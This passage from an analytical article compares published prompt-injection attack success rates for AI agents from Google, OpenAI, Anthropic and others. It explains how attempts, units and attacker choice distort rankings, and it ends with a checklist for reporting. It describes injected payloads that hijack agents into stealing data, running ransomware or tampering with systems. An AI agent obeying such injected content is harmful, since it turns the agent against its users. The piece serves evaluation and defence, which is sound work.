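The last figure is from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which mentions 129 scenarios but doesn't specify what the figure is a percentage of. It can't be a share of the scenarios, because four of 129 would be 3.1% and five would be 3.9%, so it is probably a share of attempts.

The number of attempts matters most for converting one figure into another. Two agents can both score 0.963 on a test with one attempt per scenario but differ when an attacker gets 15 attempts. If each attempt on the first agent has an independent 3.7% chance of success in every scenario, the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.963¹⁵, or 43%. If attacks on the second agent always succeed in 3.7% of scenarios and never in the rest, the attacker's chance in a random scenario is 3.7%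 however often they try.

Scores also depend on the attacks used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.998 on the connector attacks but only 0.697 on OpenAI's stronger attacks on search and function calling. A score and an attack success rate are two ways of writing the same result only when both are based on the same attacks, unit and number of attempts.

### Google and the early comparisons

Google's model card for Gemini 3 called it Google's "most secure model yet" and described "increased resistance to prompt injections", according to VentureBeat, which compared three developers' cards in February. Google reported improvements over earlier models but no absolute rates by surface or by number of attempts, so readers have no rate to convert. A fall in attack success from 50% to 40% and a fall from 5% to 0.5% would both count as increased resistance, but they would justify very different permissions for an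 agent. Google DeepMind's research report on defending Gemini covers attack methods in far more depth, but for much older models.

In the same comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but no rates by surface or for repeated attempts. By September, OpenAI had published a rate per attempt and a rate for 15 attempts, but not the separate rates for each surface that Anthropic provides.

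### FrontierBreach

Third-party tests give absolute attack success rates for the newest Gemini models and for models from Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies. The broadest is PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which covers 22 models. PromptArmor's business centers on the risk that AI vendors pose to their customers, so it benefits when models look vulnerable. It also advertises high success rates as a strength of the benchmark, which gives it a reason to drop attacks that fail.

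PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and inserted payloads modelled on attacks that its own researchers had found. In one task, the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attackers' goals include stealing data, running ransomware and tampering with systems. PromptArmor ran every model at medium reasoning effort. These are some of its results, with 95% margins of error:

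| Model | Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% ± 5.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 30.5% ± 6.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% ± 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
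| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 37.1% ± 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | DeepSeek | 51.4% ± 7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

No Mistral model is on the list. The gap between xAI's two models shows that resistance can't be predicted well from the developer alone. A higher version number doesn't guarantee better resistance either, since Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 50.0%, well above Kimi K3.

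All the published rates are whole multiples of 1/210, which suggests 210 results per model. The leaderboard is also labeled "k=5", which could mean 210 test cases with up to five attempts each, or 42 cases that PromptArmor ran five times. The margins of error are close to what 210 independent results would give. If there were only 42 cases, those margins would probably be too narrow, because repeated runs of the same case aren't independent. The same problem applies to Shade's 8,000 attempts.

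Even with the published margins, the test can't distinguish Astra from Opus 5, because the difference between 7.6% and 10.0% is only five results. Opus 5 and Sol differ by 49 results. For a team choosing a coding agent, this is indirect evidence at best, because the tasks come from professional work in general and the harness differs from Codex or Claude Code.

### A wrong ranking

Anthropic and OpenAI each report results against their own automated attacker. Anthropic reported in July that its attacker, Shade, had succeeded in 32.5% of coding scenarios against Claude Opus 5. OpenAI reported that its attacker, GPT-Red, had a 3.77% success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two figures are compared directly, Sol looks almost nine times as resistant to injection, and its perfect connector score seems to confirm it.

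But the 32.5% is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts, while the 3.77% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded. Anthropic's per-attempt rate for Opus 5 was 0.56%, so on that measure the order reverses and Sol looks almost seven times as vulnerable as Opus 5.

The team still shouldn't rely on that second ratio, because GPT-Red and Shade are different programs, the scenarios differ, and Sol had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. It needs a test in which both models faced the same attacks, such as Gray Swan's IPI benchmark. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes that benchmark's attack success rates within 15 attempts as 20.0% for Sol and 2.0% for Opus 5. *FrontierBreach* also reports a higher rate for Sol, at 33.3% compared with 10.0% for Opus 5. Two organisations using different attacks and tasks agree,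 so the first comparison almost certainly ranked the models in the wrong order.

The evidence is thinner for coding alone, since neither test gives a separate coding rate for the two models. Anthropic later reported that a stronger version of Shade succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on Opus 5, but this isn't evidence that Sol is more resistant, because no comparable result for Sol has appeared. A developer that publishes results from a harsher test will look worse than one that doesn't, regardless of how resistant their models are.

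The three GPT-5.6 models show that matching the unit isn't enough:

| Model | GPT-Red, share of attempts | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna was the most resistant of the three models against GPT-Red but the least resistant against Gray Swan's attacks. This reversal must come from the attacks, the scenarios or the way the models ran, because the number of attempts can't explain it. To reach 43.9% within 15 attempts, single attempts on Luna must have succeeded at least 3.8% of the time on average, compared with a reported rate of 3.1% for Sol, so Luna was weaker than Sol on the first attempt too. Perhaps all three models learned to recognise GPT-Red's style, but the larger ones learned something more general. Someone choosing the cheapest model for an issue-sorting agent would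 draw opposite conclusions from the two columns.

Even two figures from Gray Swan with the same number of attempts may not match. Sol's rate within 15 attempts is 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks, and OpenAI used 1,810, including some from a later competition in April. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% therefore come from different sets of attacks. If the larger set raised every model's rate by the same proportion as Sol's, Opus 5 would be at about 2.7%, still well below Astra. But newer attacks could affect Claude more or less than they affect GPT, and in *FrontierBreach* Astra did slightly better than Opus 5. The published results don't establish which of the two is more resistant.

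### Pressure from government and buyers

CAISI issued a request for information on securing AI agents in January 2026. VentureBeat quotes its warning that agents "may be susceptible to hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits". Such requests collect comments from companies and researchers but don't oblige developers to publish attack success rates.

Buyers may get figures sooner. VentureBeat reports that procurement teams have begun to ask vendors for numbers on agent security, and advises them to request a rate for each surface and to treat missing data on repeated attempts as a risk. A large customer can make providing these figures a condition of a contract. It would need to ask for more than a percentage, because a vendor could truthfully report 1.000 on connectors and nothing else.

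### The minimum a report must state

Another party needs the following facts to interpret a success rate. Each would have prevented, or at least exposed, a problem in published results:

| What to state | What happened without it, or could have |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, reasoning effort and the share of requests that any fallback answered | ChatGPT and Codex ran different models called GPT-5.6 Sol, and Opus 4.8 answered most of the requests for Fable 5.1 |
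| Harness, permissions and active safeguards | With GPT-5.4, planted code succeeded in 22.6% of runs in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode |
| Number of scenarios and a separate rate for each surface | Sonnet 4.6's overall rate of 1.41% in the bounty concealed 3.3% in coding |
| The attacker, the models it learned on, and whether the tested model trained on its attacks | Luna was the most resistant GPT-5.6 model against GPT-Red, whose attacks OpenAI had used in training, and the least resistant against Gray Swan's attacks |
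| The attacker's goal, the rule for success and the scorer's error rates | A rule about concealment doubled the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 |
| The unit, the number of attempts and whether the attacker learned between them | The same runs against Opus 4.8 gave 7.03% and 57.5% |
| Successes in each scenario | All 15 successful computer-use attempts on Opus 5 fell in one scenario of 14 |
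| The share of runs in which the payload reached the model | In Rashidi's test, the rate fell from 60% to 20% mostly because agents stopped before reading the payload |
| Completion of legitimate tasks, and false positives | PIGuard cut Gemini's completed tasks from 74% to 39% |
| Changes since the last report, with an older model tested again | GPT-5.5's connector score went from 0.963 to 1.000 without a specific explanation |

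Anyone repeating the test also needs the scenarios, payloads and scoring code. A developer can share these in confidence with an evaluator if publishing them would help attackers.

OpenAI's Gray Swan result for Astra meets part of this standard. OpenAI names the source of the attacks, their number, the three surfaces, the 15 attempts and the way it averaged the results. It says that Astra ran with safeguards on, but not whether Sol did. The text and caption also leave out the number of scenarios, the rate for coding and the share of legitimate tasks that Astra completed. Gray Swan's runs should already contain the number of scenarios and the coding rate, so OpenAI could add both to the card without another test.
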